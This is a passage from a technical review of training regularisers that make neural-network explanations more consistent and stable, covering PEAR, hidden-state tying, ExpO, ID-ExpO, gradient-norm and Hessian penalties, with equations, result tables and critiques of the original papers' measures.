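Schwarzschild and colleagues next tested their expectation that consensus training makes networks more linear. They drew contour lines of one logit on the plane through three random test points. A linear model has straight, evenly spaced contours. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 0.75 and 0.95, the networks' contours often became straighter and closer to those of a linear model on the same plane. To measure linearity, they fitted a linear regression to the logit on each of ten such planes and recorded the mean absolute error.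 On Electricity, the error fell as $\lambda$ rose.

The authors conclude that making the network more linear is not enough on its own to raise agreement between explainers. They tested this by training without the consensus loss and using weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Strong weight decay reduced the error of the linear fit about as much as the consensus loss did, but agreement barely improved.

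The comparison uses an absolute error in logits, which depends on the function's scale as well as its shape. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which tends to shrink the logits, and the error then falls even if the function keeps the same shape. For example, halving the function $2x_1^2 + 3x_2$ from the first section halves its distance from the best linear fit. At $(1,1)$ the gradient becomes $(2, 1.5)$ and Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 1.5)$, so the two still rank the features in opposite orders. Dividing the error by the spread of the logits would avoid this problem.

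Size is unlikely to fully explain the result, though. At the strongest weight decay, accuracy on Electricity dropped from 81.3% to 76.9%, more than halfway to that of logistic regression. Rescaling the logits alone would not change any predicted class, so the shape of the function must have changed too. Consensus training at $\lambda = 0.75$ kept accuracy at 79.0% on the same data and did raise agreement. So even with the flawed measure, the consensus loss seems to have an effect that general simplification does not.

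It remains unclear what that something is. Perfect agreement doesn't require linearity, because the loss compares orders and proportions. For the function $a x_1^2 + b x_2$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the two explainers rank different features first at $(1,1)$. Raising $a$ to 4 makes the function more curved, but the attributions become $(8, 3)$ and $(4, 3)$, so both correlations are 1. The squared-distance penalty in the first section would have pushed $a$ to zero instead. Agreement is easier to get this way at one input than at every input, since the same function still produces opposite orders at $x_1 = 0.5$.

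A network can also make rankings agree by spreading the importance of its features further apart. At $(1,3)$, the gradient of $2x_1 + x_2$ is $(2, 1)$, but multiplying it by the input gives $(2, 3)$, so the top feature changes. For $10x_1 + x_2$ the scores are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 3)$, and the order stays the same. This kind of change might explain how a loss on two gradient-based explainers improved their agreement with LIME and SHAP, which weight decay failed to do. It would alter what the network relies on, not only how smooth the network is. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure how the weight of individual features shifted.

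### Work since 2023

The evidence for PEAR still seems to come from these original experiments. No independent replication or direct extension to other pairs of explainers appears to have come out between 2024 and 2026, though a small or obscure one could exist. The PEAR paper suggested trying other pairs, other architectures such as transformers, and other paths for Integrated Gradients that pass through realistic data. It also left open whether people make better judgements about a model after consensus training, which would require a study with practitioners.

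Related methods base the explanation term on something other than a second explainer. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) studies text classifiers trained to pull attributions towards human rationales, the words that annotators regard as justifying a label. Its objective has the same form as PEAR's, but it needs annotations, and words that annotators did not mark may still be valid evidence for the label. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) builds its explanation term from two tests of faithfulness. Deletion removes features in order of their attribution scores and tracks how quickly the prediction weakens, and insertion adds them in the same order and tracks how quickly it recovers. This term ties the attribution to how the network's output responds when features change, which a consensus loss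 does not do.

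## Raising agreement indirectly, through text representations and local linear fit

Training can make explainers agree more closely even when the loss doesn't compare them. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) did this for text classifiers by changing how the network represents each word. ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization), an earlier method for tabular data, trains networks that a linear function can approximate well around each data point. Its designers wanted more accurate explanations and did not measure agreement, but a mathematical result connects the two. A later variant, ID-ExpO, trains on scores from two faithfulness tests.

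### Hidden states that stay close to their words

A text classifier turns each word into a vector $e_t$, its embedding. From the embeddings it computes a hidden state $h_t$ for every position, which also carries information from the surrounding words, and it combines the hidden states into a prediction. After natural training, the hidden states within a text are often very similar, so each one describes the text as a whole more than its own word. Jukić and colleagues suspected that this makes it hard for explainers to trace importance back to single words. They tested two terms that keep the hidden states distinct:

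$$R_{\text{conicity}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad R_{\text{tying}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|h_t - e_t\|^2 ,$$

where $T$ is the number of words and $\bar h$ is the mean hidden state. Conicity is close to 1 when all hidden states point in the same direction, so penalising it spreads them out. Tying pulls each hidden state towards the embedding of its own word. If tying succeeded completely, the hidden states would carry no context, and the classifier would only combine separate word vectors. Both terms come from earlier attempts to make attention weights more faithful: Tutek and Šnajder had proposed tying themselves, and other researchers had proposed conicity. (Attention weights set how much each hidden state contributes to the prediction.)

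The experiments used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer, on four two-class tasks. The models predicted the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and of shorter film comments (SST), whether a sentence is subjective (SUBJ), and whether a question asks about a person or a thing (TREC). Jukić and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and a SHAP-based variant of each, but left out LIME because it would have taken too long to run on every test text.

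### How much of the gain comes from the measure

Jukić and colleagues changed both the training and the measure of agreement. They argue for Pearson correlation instead of Kendall's $\tau$, which earlier studies of text had used. In their example, two explainers score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's $\tau$ is $-0.43$, while Pearson correlation is 0.99.

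The table averages their results over the four datasets and all six pairs of explainers.

| Network | Measure | Natural training | Conicity | Tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| LSTM | Pearson | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| DistilBERT | Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DistilBERT | Pearson | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Over both networks, average agreement rises from 0.32 with natural training and Kendall's $\tau$ to 0.71 with tying and Pearson correlation. Switching only the measure raises it from 0.32 to 0.48, and so does tying alone, still measured by Kendall's $\tau$. Each change therefore accounts for about half of the total increase, but only tying changes the attributions.

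Pearson correlation $r$ and Kendall's $\tau$ have different scales, which can explain the higher Pearson values that Jukić and colleagues take as a sign that Pearson is the better measure. For normally distributed scores, $\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so a Pearson correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.32, and these are exactly the two averages under natural training. Their example makes a better case for Pearson, but it also shows that a single extreme score can dominate Pearson correlation, since both measures would be $-1$ without the word "great".

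Tying raised agreement on both measures for every network and dataset. Conicity lowered agreement in 5 of 16 comparisons, so the paper's claim of a consistent improvement holds only for tying. The averages for the LSTM also somewhat overstate its agreement. On that network, DeepLIFT and its SHAP variant had a correlation of 1.00 before any regularisation, while on TREC the $\tau$ between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients was only 0.15.

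Tying lowered the LSTM's F1 by three points on SUBJ and IMDB but did not lower it on the other two datasets. DistilBERT lost at most one point and gained two on IMDB. However, Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest regularisation that kept F1 within three points of the original network's on validation data, so this rule largely determined how big the loss could be.

### Least agreement on the easiest texts

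Jukić and colleagues also grouped the texts by how often the network classified them correctly over five training epochs. Easy texts were classified correctly every time, hard texts never, and ambiguous texts two or three times. The explainers agreed most on ambiguous texts, even though the evidence should be more obvious in easy ones. Averaged over the datasets, Pearson correlation under natural training was 0.30 on easy texts, 0.35 on hard ones and 0.44 on ambiguous ones. Tying raised these to 0.52, 0.51 and 0.65. Treating agreement as a sign of a reliable prediction would therefore tend to favour predictions the network is unsure about.

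The paper suggests that an easy text contains more evidence than the network needs, so small changes barely affect the output and gradient-based explainers get little information. In support, it reports that the text's overall representation was less sensitive to changes in the embeddings when the network was more confident (a correlation of $-0.39$). The paper calls this sensitivity a measure of curvature, but it is the size of a first derivative and so measures slope.

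After tying, the gap in agreement between easy and ambiguous texts hardly narrowed, from 0.14 to 0.13, even though the correlation between confidence and slope almost disappeared. If flatness caused the gap, removing that correlation should have closed it. Another reason to doubt this explanation is that Integrated Gradients was designed to handle functions that level off, as the first section showed. The finding appears on all four datasets, but its cause is still unknown.

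### ExpO's penalty on a poor linear fit

A single local explanation supports no conclusion about a model's behaviour at neighbouring inputs unless one already knows that the model is simple or robust there, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues. ExpO tries to make the model simple there by training. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. For each training point $x$, their fidelity term samples $m$ nearby points $x'_j$, runs the network on them, fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares, and penalises the remaining error:

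$$R(\theta, x) = \min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f_\theta(x'_j) - \beta_0 - \beta \cdot x'_j\big)^2 .$$

Least squares has a closed-form solution, so the software can differentiate through the fit. The nearby points come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ around $x$. For a quadratic function with input Hessian $H$, the expected penalty is then

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{2}\,\|H\|_F^2 ,$$

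where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $H$. For $2x_1^2 + 3x_2$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives 0.5. The coefficient 3 adds nothing, because a linear function of any steepness fits itself perfectly. So in a small neighbourhood, the fidelity term acts as a penalty on input curvature, without computing any second derivatives with respect to the input.

The fit needs more sampled points than features, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of features. Plumb and colleagues therefore also tried a version that takes less computation, varying one randomly chosen feature at a time. This version cannot detect interactions. For example, the function $x_1x_2$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so its penalty is zero.

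They trained networks on seven regression datasets and evaluated them on test data with LIME and with MAPLE, an explainer that learns its neighbourhoods from the data. The table compares natural training with training that uses the full fidelity term. It omits one dataset where the true relationship is almost linear. Fit error is the mean squared difference between LIME's linear function and the network near the input. Instability is the mean squared change in LIME's coefficients between nearby inputs.

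| Dataset | Prediction error | LIME fit error | LIME instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel consumption | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.0220 → 0.0050 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.0110 → 0.0023 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.003 | 0.0013 → 0.0001 |
| Song release year | 0.58 → 0.56 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 |

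Explanations improved on every dataset without a clear loss of accuracy. On an eighth task, predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy was 83.4% with the full term, 83.0% without it, and 82.0% with the version that needs less computation. Plumb and colleagues chose the regularisation weight that gave the lowest validation loss, so these results don't rule out a trade-off between fidelity and accuracy. When they raised the weight on a breast cancer dataset, LIME's fit error fell from 0.1 to 0.0035, but accuracy fell too. Ordinary penalties on the size of the network's weights had almost no effect on the explanations.

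The fidelity term also changed how the network used its features, with little effect on how accurately it predicted house prices. For one house, LIME's fit error was 0.0033 on both the network trained with the term and the one trained without it, so its coefficients describe both about equally well. Adding the term moved the coefficient for the share of lower-status residents from $-0.24$ to $-0.47$, and the one for property tax from $-0.26$ to $-0.10$.

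### A user study and a stability term

Plumb and colleagues then tested whether better fidelity helps people. They recruited 60 participants online and kept 54 after removing those with extremely long rounds. Each participant saw the same house under a naturally trained network and an ExpO network. The task was to bring the predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. The explanation showed the expected effect of each possible change and was updated after every step. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge about houses.

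Participants needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the naturally trained one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO, 11 chose natural training and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the naturally trained network cited how quickly or easily they reached the goal. Plumb and colleagues suspect that these participants benefited from the network's erratic price predictions, which could jump into the target range unexpectedly. A simple program that followed the explanations also did better with ExpO. The task involves predicting the effect of small changes, which closely matches what the fidelity term optimises, so the results give little information about other uses of explanations.

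ExpO's stability term, which the authors tested on images of handwritten digits, is simpler:

$$R(\theta, x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(f_\theta(x'_j) - f_\theta(x)\big)^2 .$$

Despite its name, this penalty applies to changes in the network's output and involves no attributions. For a linear function $w \cdot x$ and independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, its expected value is $\sigma^2\|w\|^2$, so it favours small gradients. Accuracy stayed at 99%, and the instability of the gradient maps fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. However, instability was measured as a squared distance, so it depends on the size of the scores. Dividing every gradient by 93 would give the same improvement without changing the relative importance of any pixel. Plumb and colleagues report that the maps also followed the pen strokes more clearly, which rescaling can't explain, but they did not quantify this.

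### From a good linear fit to agreement

The link between fidelity and agreement comes from Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. They studied a version of LIME for continuous features, C-LIME, which samples points from a Gaussian around the input and fits a linear function to the outputs. It drops standard LIME's distance weights, its penalty and its step of sorting feature values into bins. If SmoothGrad draws its noisy copies $a$ from the same Gaussian, with mean $x$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then

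$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(a)\big] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, f(a)\big).$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's attribution, and the right side is C-LIME's, the slope of the best linear fit. The two are equal by Stein's lemma, an identity for Gaussian variables, even if the function is not linear. With finite samples, they differ by sampling error.

So these two explainers can disagree systematically only if they use different neighbourhoods, and a good linear fit makes the choice of neighbourhood matter less. Suppose the network is almost linear, with slope $w$, throughout a wide region around $x$. C-LIME and SmoothGrad then both return roughly $w$ for any neighbourhood that covers much of this region. If the function has no fine ripples, the plain gradient is also close to $w$. This is how ExpO should bring LIME-type and gradient-type scores together.

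The condition about ripples matters because a function can be close to a straight line while its gradient varies widely. For example, a straight line fits $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$ with a mean squared error of about 0.00005, so the fidelity term would hardly penalise this function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, C-LIME and SmoothGrad both return a slope of 1, but the gradient is $1 + \cos(100x)$, which is 2 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x \approx 0.031$. Plumb and colleagues make the same point with a drawing of two nearby tangents that differ sharply. A limit on the curvature would rule out this case, and the next section covers penalties of that kind.

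Integrated Gradients and mask-based LIME evaluate the network all the way to the baseline, so a good fit near the input is not enough for them. Plumb and colleagues standardised their features, so a baseline of zeros is the average data point. A feature value one standard deviation from the average is twice as far from the baseline as the $\sigma$ of 0.5 used in training. ExpO might also straighten the function over that distance if many training points lie in between, but the loss does not guarantee this. Even on a perfectly linear network, the difference in units that Han and colleagues describe remains.

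Plumb and colleagues did not compare LIME with the gradient in any experiment, so the size of the effect on agreement is unknown. The closest evidence, the PEAR experiment with weight decay, suggests that a more linear function is not always enough to raise agreement.

### Training on insertion and deletion scores

Yoshikawa and Iwata developed ID-ExpO in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*. Their loss uses the insertion and deletion tests directly. Let $\phi$ be the attribution for an image, and let $b$ be a blank background. The insertion test keeps the $s$ highest-scoring pixels and fills the rest with $b$. This hard choice has no useful derivative, so ID-ExpO blends the image and the background:

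$$\tilde x_i = r_i x_i + (1 - r_i)\, b_i, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau_0(\phi_i - t_s)}} ,$$

where $t_s$ lies halfway between the $s$-th and the next highest score, and $\tau_0$ sets how sharp the cut is. The deletion test swaps $x_i$ and $b_i$. Writing $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class, the two training terms are

$$R_{\text{ins}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p_y(\text{top } s \text{ inserted}), \qquad R_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log\frac{p_y(\text{top } s \text{ deleted})}{p_y(x)} .$$

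They fall when a few high-scoring pixels are enough for a confident prediction and when removing those pixels destroys that prediction. $S$ was 30% or 50% of the pixels. The explainer can be LIME, KernelSHAP or Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heat map from the internal layers of an image network. With LIME, each weight update required 25,600 masked images.

On two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, ID-ExpO achieved the best insertion and deletion scores except with Grad-CAM on STL-10. With Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10, both scores improved for 57.8% of test images, compared with 34.6% after the same fine-tuning without ID-ExpO's terms. Versions of ExpO's fidelity and stability terms adapted to images reached 38.7% and 41.9%, so a good linear fit improved these scores only a little. Accuracy was comparable at the 50% setting and lower at 30%. Yoshikawa and Iwata think the terms forced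 the network to rely on too little of the image at 30%. The scores also improved on six tabular datasets, though accuracy sometimes fell with KernelSHAP.

These gains are hard to interpret because the same scores were used for training, choosing the settings and evaluation, although the test images were new. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that two related scores for text can be raised without changing a classifier's predictions or explanations on complete texts. These scores measure how confident the classifier remains when it is given only the highlighted words, or everything except them. The method adds a detector that recognises such incomplete texts and sets the confidence to whatever gives the best score.

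For film reviews, this trick raised the score for removing the highlighted words from 0.18 to 0.89 when the words were selected by attention weight, and from 0.01 to 0.65 when they were selected at random. Even the random selection scored well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the trick. A network trained with ID-ExpO contains no such detector, but it too can lower both terms by changing how it responds to masked images, even if its attributions for complete images become no more faithful.

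Yoshikawa and Iwata reasonably reply that ordinary networks have never seen masked images and may respond to them erratically, so some training on such images makes the tests more meaningful. They also measured sensitivity-$n$, a score outside the loss that removes random patches and compares the drop in confidence with the patches' total attribution. ID-ExpO improved it on both image datasets. That is evidence against narrow overfitting to the insertion and deletion scores, but sensitivity-$n$ also relies on masked images. A more direct control would run the same training with random scores in place of the explainer's. If insertion and deletion then improved just as much, the gain would come from the network's response to masks. ID-ExpO also lacks a user test like ExpO's, in which participants changed real feature values without masks.

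## Penalties on the size and curvature of the input gradient

ExpO's fidelity term can miss fine ripples in a function. Penalising the input gradient directly, either for its size or for how fast it changes, can avoid this. Penalties on the size came first and were designed mainly to make predictions better or more robust. Shrinking the gradient does not automatically stabilise attributions, because a small gradient can change direction as easily as a large one.

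### The gradient-norm penalty

Drucker and LeCun introduced the gradient-norm penalty in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived it as a defence against small input changes designed to cause errors. Their explanation term is the squared length of the gradient of the task loss:

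$$R(\theta, x) = \big\|\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{task}}(f_\theta(x), y)\big\|^2 .$$

For a small step $\delta$, the loss changes by about $\nabla_x \ell \cdot \delta$, which is at most $\|\nabla_x \ell\|\,\|\delta\|$, so a small gradient limits how much the step can raise the loss. Training with the penalty requires differentiating through the backward pass that computes the input gradient, which Drucker and LeCun called double backpropagation. In the 2017 experiments, this slightly more than doubled the training time per batch. The penalty is a special case of the attribution penalties in the next section.

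Ross and Doshi-Velez had another reason to change the network. Raw gradient maps of image networks look noisy, and explainers such as SmoothGrad remove the noise by averaging. But the network may really be sensitive to the background pixels highlighted in a noisy map, and averaging would then hide that sensitivity.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters (notMNIST), and attacked them by moving every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On images altered to attack other networks, the gradient-penalised networks generally kept the highest accuracy at large $\varepsilon$, though adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the value it used in training. The penalised networks seemed more vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves. The researchers chose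 the regularisation weight that gave the best accuracy under attack, among those that kept at least 97% of normal accuracy.

The evidence that the gradients became easier to read is weaker. The penalised networks' maps look smoother and follow the digits better, but Ross and Doshi-Velez judged this by eye and make no quantitative claim. A pilot study offers some indirect support. In it, 11 people saw images that an attack had altered until the network predicted a particular wrong digit. On MNIST, they also read the wrong digit in 16.4% of the images made for the penalised network and 2.0% of those made for the naturally trained one. On SVHN, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. Since these attacks use the input gradients, the penalised network's gradients may point to features that people also use. The study was too small to settle this. The p-values were 0.07 and 0.08 for a related measure,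 how often people found the network's mistake unreasonable. No experiment tested whether the gradient maps stayed the same when the input changed slightly.

### What keeps the gradient's direction stable

The ranking and signs of gradient scores depend only on the gradient's direction. Let $g = \nabla f(x)$ and let $u = g/\|g\|$ be the same vector scaled to length 1. After a small step $\delta$, the gradient is about $g + H\delta$, where $H$ is the input Hessian. The part of $H\delta$ that is parallel to $g$ changes only the gradient's length. The part at right angles to $g$ turns it, so

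$$\Delta u \approx \frac{(I - uu^\top)\,H\delta}{\|g\|}, \qquad \|\Delta u\| \lesssim \frac{\|H\|_2\,\|\delta\|}{\|g\|},$$

where $\|H\|_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of $H$.

The function $2x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has the gradient $(4, 3)$ at $(1,1)$, with length 5. A step of 0.1 in $x_1$ changes the gradient by $H\delta = (0.4, 0)$, which has a component of 0.32 along the original gradient and 0.24 at right angles to it. The gradient therefore turns by about $0.24/5 = 0.048$ radians, or just under three degrees.

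Dividing the function by ten divides both $H$ and $g$ by ten. A gradient-norm penalty on this function then falls by a factor of 100, but the gradient turns just as far as before and every ranking stays the same. A steeper function can even be more stable. Raising the coefficient of $x_2$ from 3 to 30 makes the gradient about six times longer without adding curvature, and the same step turns it by only 0.013 radians. A penalty should therefore control the curvature relative to the size of the gradient, specifically the part of the curvature that turns the gradient.

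Ross and Doshi-Velez also tested distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first. The results show that small gradients can be misleading even about robustness. The second network's loss gradients were so close to zero that attacks based on them often left the image unchanged, but images altered to fool other networks fooled it about as often as they fooled an undefended network. Its predictions had become extremely confident, which flattened the loss without making the network less sensitive to its inputs.

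Whether a turn changes the ranking also depends on the gaps between scores. Feature $i$ falls below feature $j$ only if the step changes the difference between their scores by more than the gap $g_i - g_j$. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore trains networks to widen these gaps instead of penalizing curvature.

### Why ReLU networks need special treatment

The derivation assumes that $f$ has a useful second derivative, which a ReLU network lacks. The network divides the input space into regions. Each logit is exactly linear within a region, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a function that is, apart from a constant factor,

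$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2).$$

At $(1, -1.1)$ only the second unit is active, and the gradient is $(1, -1)$. At $(1, -0.9)$ both units are active, and the gradient is $(2, 0)$. The output has only changed from 2.1 to 2.0, but the second feature's score has gone to zero. The Hessian is zero at both points, so a penalty on it would also be zero and could not change the weights.

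Dombrowski and colleagues handle this in their theory by treating the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, which is zero everywhere except at the kink and integrates to 1. Integrating the curvature along a path then gives a finite jump in the gradient at each kink. The resulting bound on the change in the gradient depends only on the network's weights and the number of kinks on the path. For training, a more practical option is to replace ReLU with a smooth function.

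### Softplus, weight decay and a Hessian penalty

The change in the gradient between two inputs is the sum of all the small changes $H\delta$ along a path that connects them. Dombrowski and colleagues use this to bound the effect of any attribution attack. If the Frobenius norm of $H$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $H^*$ and the path has length $L$, then

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x_{\text{adv}})\| \le H^* L .$$

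To make $H^*$ small, they first replace ReLU with softplus,

$$s_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big),$$

whose slope is at most 1 and whose second derivative is at most $\beta/4$. Large values of $\beta$ approximate ReLU, and small values give a gentler bend. For a fully connected softplus network with layer weights $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(M)}$, they prove that

$$\|H\|_F \le \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \Big(\prod_{l \le m} \|W^{(l)}\|_F^2 \prod_{l > m} \|W^{(l)}\|_F\Big).$$

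This suggests two ways to reduce curvature: a smaller $\beta$ and smaller weights, which weight decay provides.

The bound limits the absolute change in the gradient, so it also becomes smaller when the whole function is scaled down. In a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v \cdot s_\beta(Wx)$, halving the output weights $v$ halves both the gradient and the Hessian, which leaves the gradient's direction and the rankings unchanged. Halving the input weights $W$ halves the gradient but divides the Hessian by about four, since $W$ enters it twice, so the curvature falls relative to the gradient. In a ReLU network without biases, however, halving $W$ just halves $f$, so weight decay can stabilise rankings there only by changing the weights unevenly.

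A softplus network can compensate exactly for a lower $\beta$ by scaling up its first-layer weights and biases and scaling down its output weights, so in principle $\beta$ does not limit the functions it can represent. But Dombrowski and colleagues found that the weights stayed about the same size whatever the value of $\beta$, so training did not make this adjustment.

Their third method adds $\|H\|_F^2$ to the loss. Computing the whole Hessian would take one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 for a small colour image. They estimate the norm from a random vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries, using

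$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Hv\|^2 = \|H\|_F^2 .$$

The software computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $v$, and differentiates the result with respect to the input, which gives $Hv$. Another pass gives the derivative with respect to the weights. With one random vector per image, the estimated norm had a relative error of about 6%. The method needs softplus because $Hv$ would be zero in a ReLU network.

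Dombrowski and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the test images and measured the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps of the original and noisy images. The table shows the effect of adding one method after another.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Correlation of gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
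| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8 | 0.32 |
| With weight decay | 88.6 | 0.45 |
| With softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 88.8 | 0.49 |
| With Hessian penalty, $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | 88.2 | 0.73 |
| With Hessian penalty, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ | 86.5 | 0.88 |
| With Hessian penalty, $\lambda = 10^{-2}$ | 82.7 | 0.90 |

The network with all three methods and $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ is more stable and more accurate than the original network, but weight decay accounts for the gain in accuracy. It is 0.4 points less accurate than the network with only weight decay, but its correlation is 0.73 rather than 0.45. The strongest penalties reduce accuracy by several points and add little further stability. Smoothing alone is less efficient. Lowering $\beta$ to 1 gives a correlation of 0.63 at an accuracy of 86.8%, whereas the Hessian penalty gives 0.88 at almost the same accuracy.

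Pearson correlation ignores the scale of the scores, so smaller gradients alone can't explain these gains. With all three methods, the correlation also rose for other explainers, from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input and from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. Weight decay helped here, but Plumb and colleagues found that penalties on weight size had almost no effect on LIME's explanations of tabular data, so the benefit may depend on the kind of network or explainer.

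Although the theory covers deliberate attacks, the experiments used only random noise. For noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature, the expected squared change in the gradient is $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$ to first order, so the penalty targets what the noise test measures. An attacker can instead choose the direction in which the gradient changes most, and the size of that change depends on the largest eigenvalue of $H$. The penalty also acts only at the training images, while the bound needs low curvature along the whole path.

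### A penalty on the largest eigenvalue

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, penalise the largest eigenvalue and test the result with attacks. To first order, a step of length $r$ changes the gradient by at most $r$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), keeps ReLU and takes the Hessian of the task loss instead of the Hessian of a logit. The cross-entropy is a smooth function of the logits, so the loss has curvature even inside a region where all the logits are linear. Let $W$ now be the matrix whose columns are the input gradients of the logits, and let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities. Inside a region, the Hessian of the loss is

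$$\tilde H = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top .$$

The formula contains only first derivatives of the network. The matrix it gives has the same non-zero eigenvalues as a much smaller matrix with one row per class, so for CIFAR-10 the software can compute them from a $10 \times 10$ matrix instead of a $3{,}072 \times 3{,}072$ one.

A calculation with two classes shows what the penalty does. Let $m$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the other, and $q$ the probability of the wrong class. The cross-entropy is $\ell = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$, and so

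$$\nabla \ell = -q\,\nabla m, \qquad \nabla^2 \ell = q(1-q)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top - q\,\nabla^2 m .$$

In a ReLU network, $\nabla^2 m$ is zero inside each region, which leaves only the first term, whose largest eigenvalue is $q(1-q)\|\nabla m\|^2$. SSR therefore penalises the size of the gradient, with more weight on uncertain predictions. Multiplying the first term by any step gives a multiple of $\nabla m$, so the penalised curvature changes the length of the loss gradient but not its direction. With ten classes, the formula includes some changes of direction, because the loss gradient is a weighted sum of logit gradients and the weights change with the probabilities. In both cases, the formula omits the jumps at region boundaries, which are the only source of instability in the logit gradient itself.

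Even so, SSR made attributions harder to attack. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked 500 images with changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. The attack tried to push the 20 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 20. They report areas under a curve, which give average scores when divided by the curve's width of 3. Each cell shows the top-20 intersection first and the rank correlation second.

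| Explainer | Natural training | SSR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.17 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.74 | 0.14 / 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 / 0.65 | 0.35 / 0.79 | 0.34 / 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad times input | 0.25 / 0.56 | 0.35 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.67 |

SSR did better than natural training in every comparison, but the attack still replaced at least 65% of the top pixels on average. The formula does not explain why rankings became more stable. Wang and colleagues did not include a network trained with the plain gradient-norm penalty, which would have shown whether the curvature formula adds anything.

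We can learn little from the comparison with adversarial training because the adversarial network trained on very weak attacks. Each attack could change an image by a total length of at most 0.25 on a scale where pixels range from 0 to 255, which is less than one brightness level in a single pixel. Wang and colleagues note that adversarial training gave much more stable attributions when they rescaled the pixels to lie between 0 and 1, which makes the same limit 255 times larger relative to the pixel range.

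Wang and colleagues say that SSR causes no significant loss of accuracy, but this can't be confirmed from their figures. They report a training accuracy of 81.2% for SSR and 82.9% for adversarial training, but they give no figure for natural training and no test accuracy. Raising the regularisation weight from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy after 25 passes over the data from 81% to 62%, and it didn't consistently improve stability.

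### Curvature relative to the gradient

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define curvature so that the scale of the function hardly affects it:

$$C_f(x) = \frac{\|\nabla^2 f(x)\|_2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2 + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero and $f$ is the loss. They prove that if $C_f$ is at most $C$ everywhere, then

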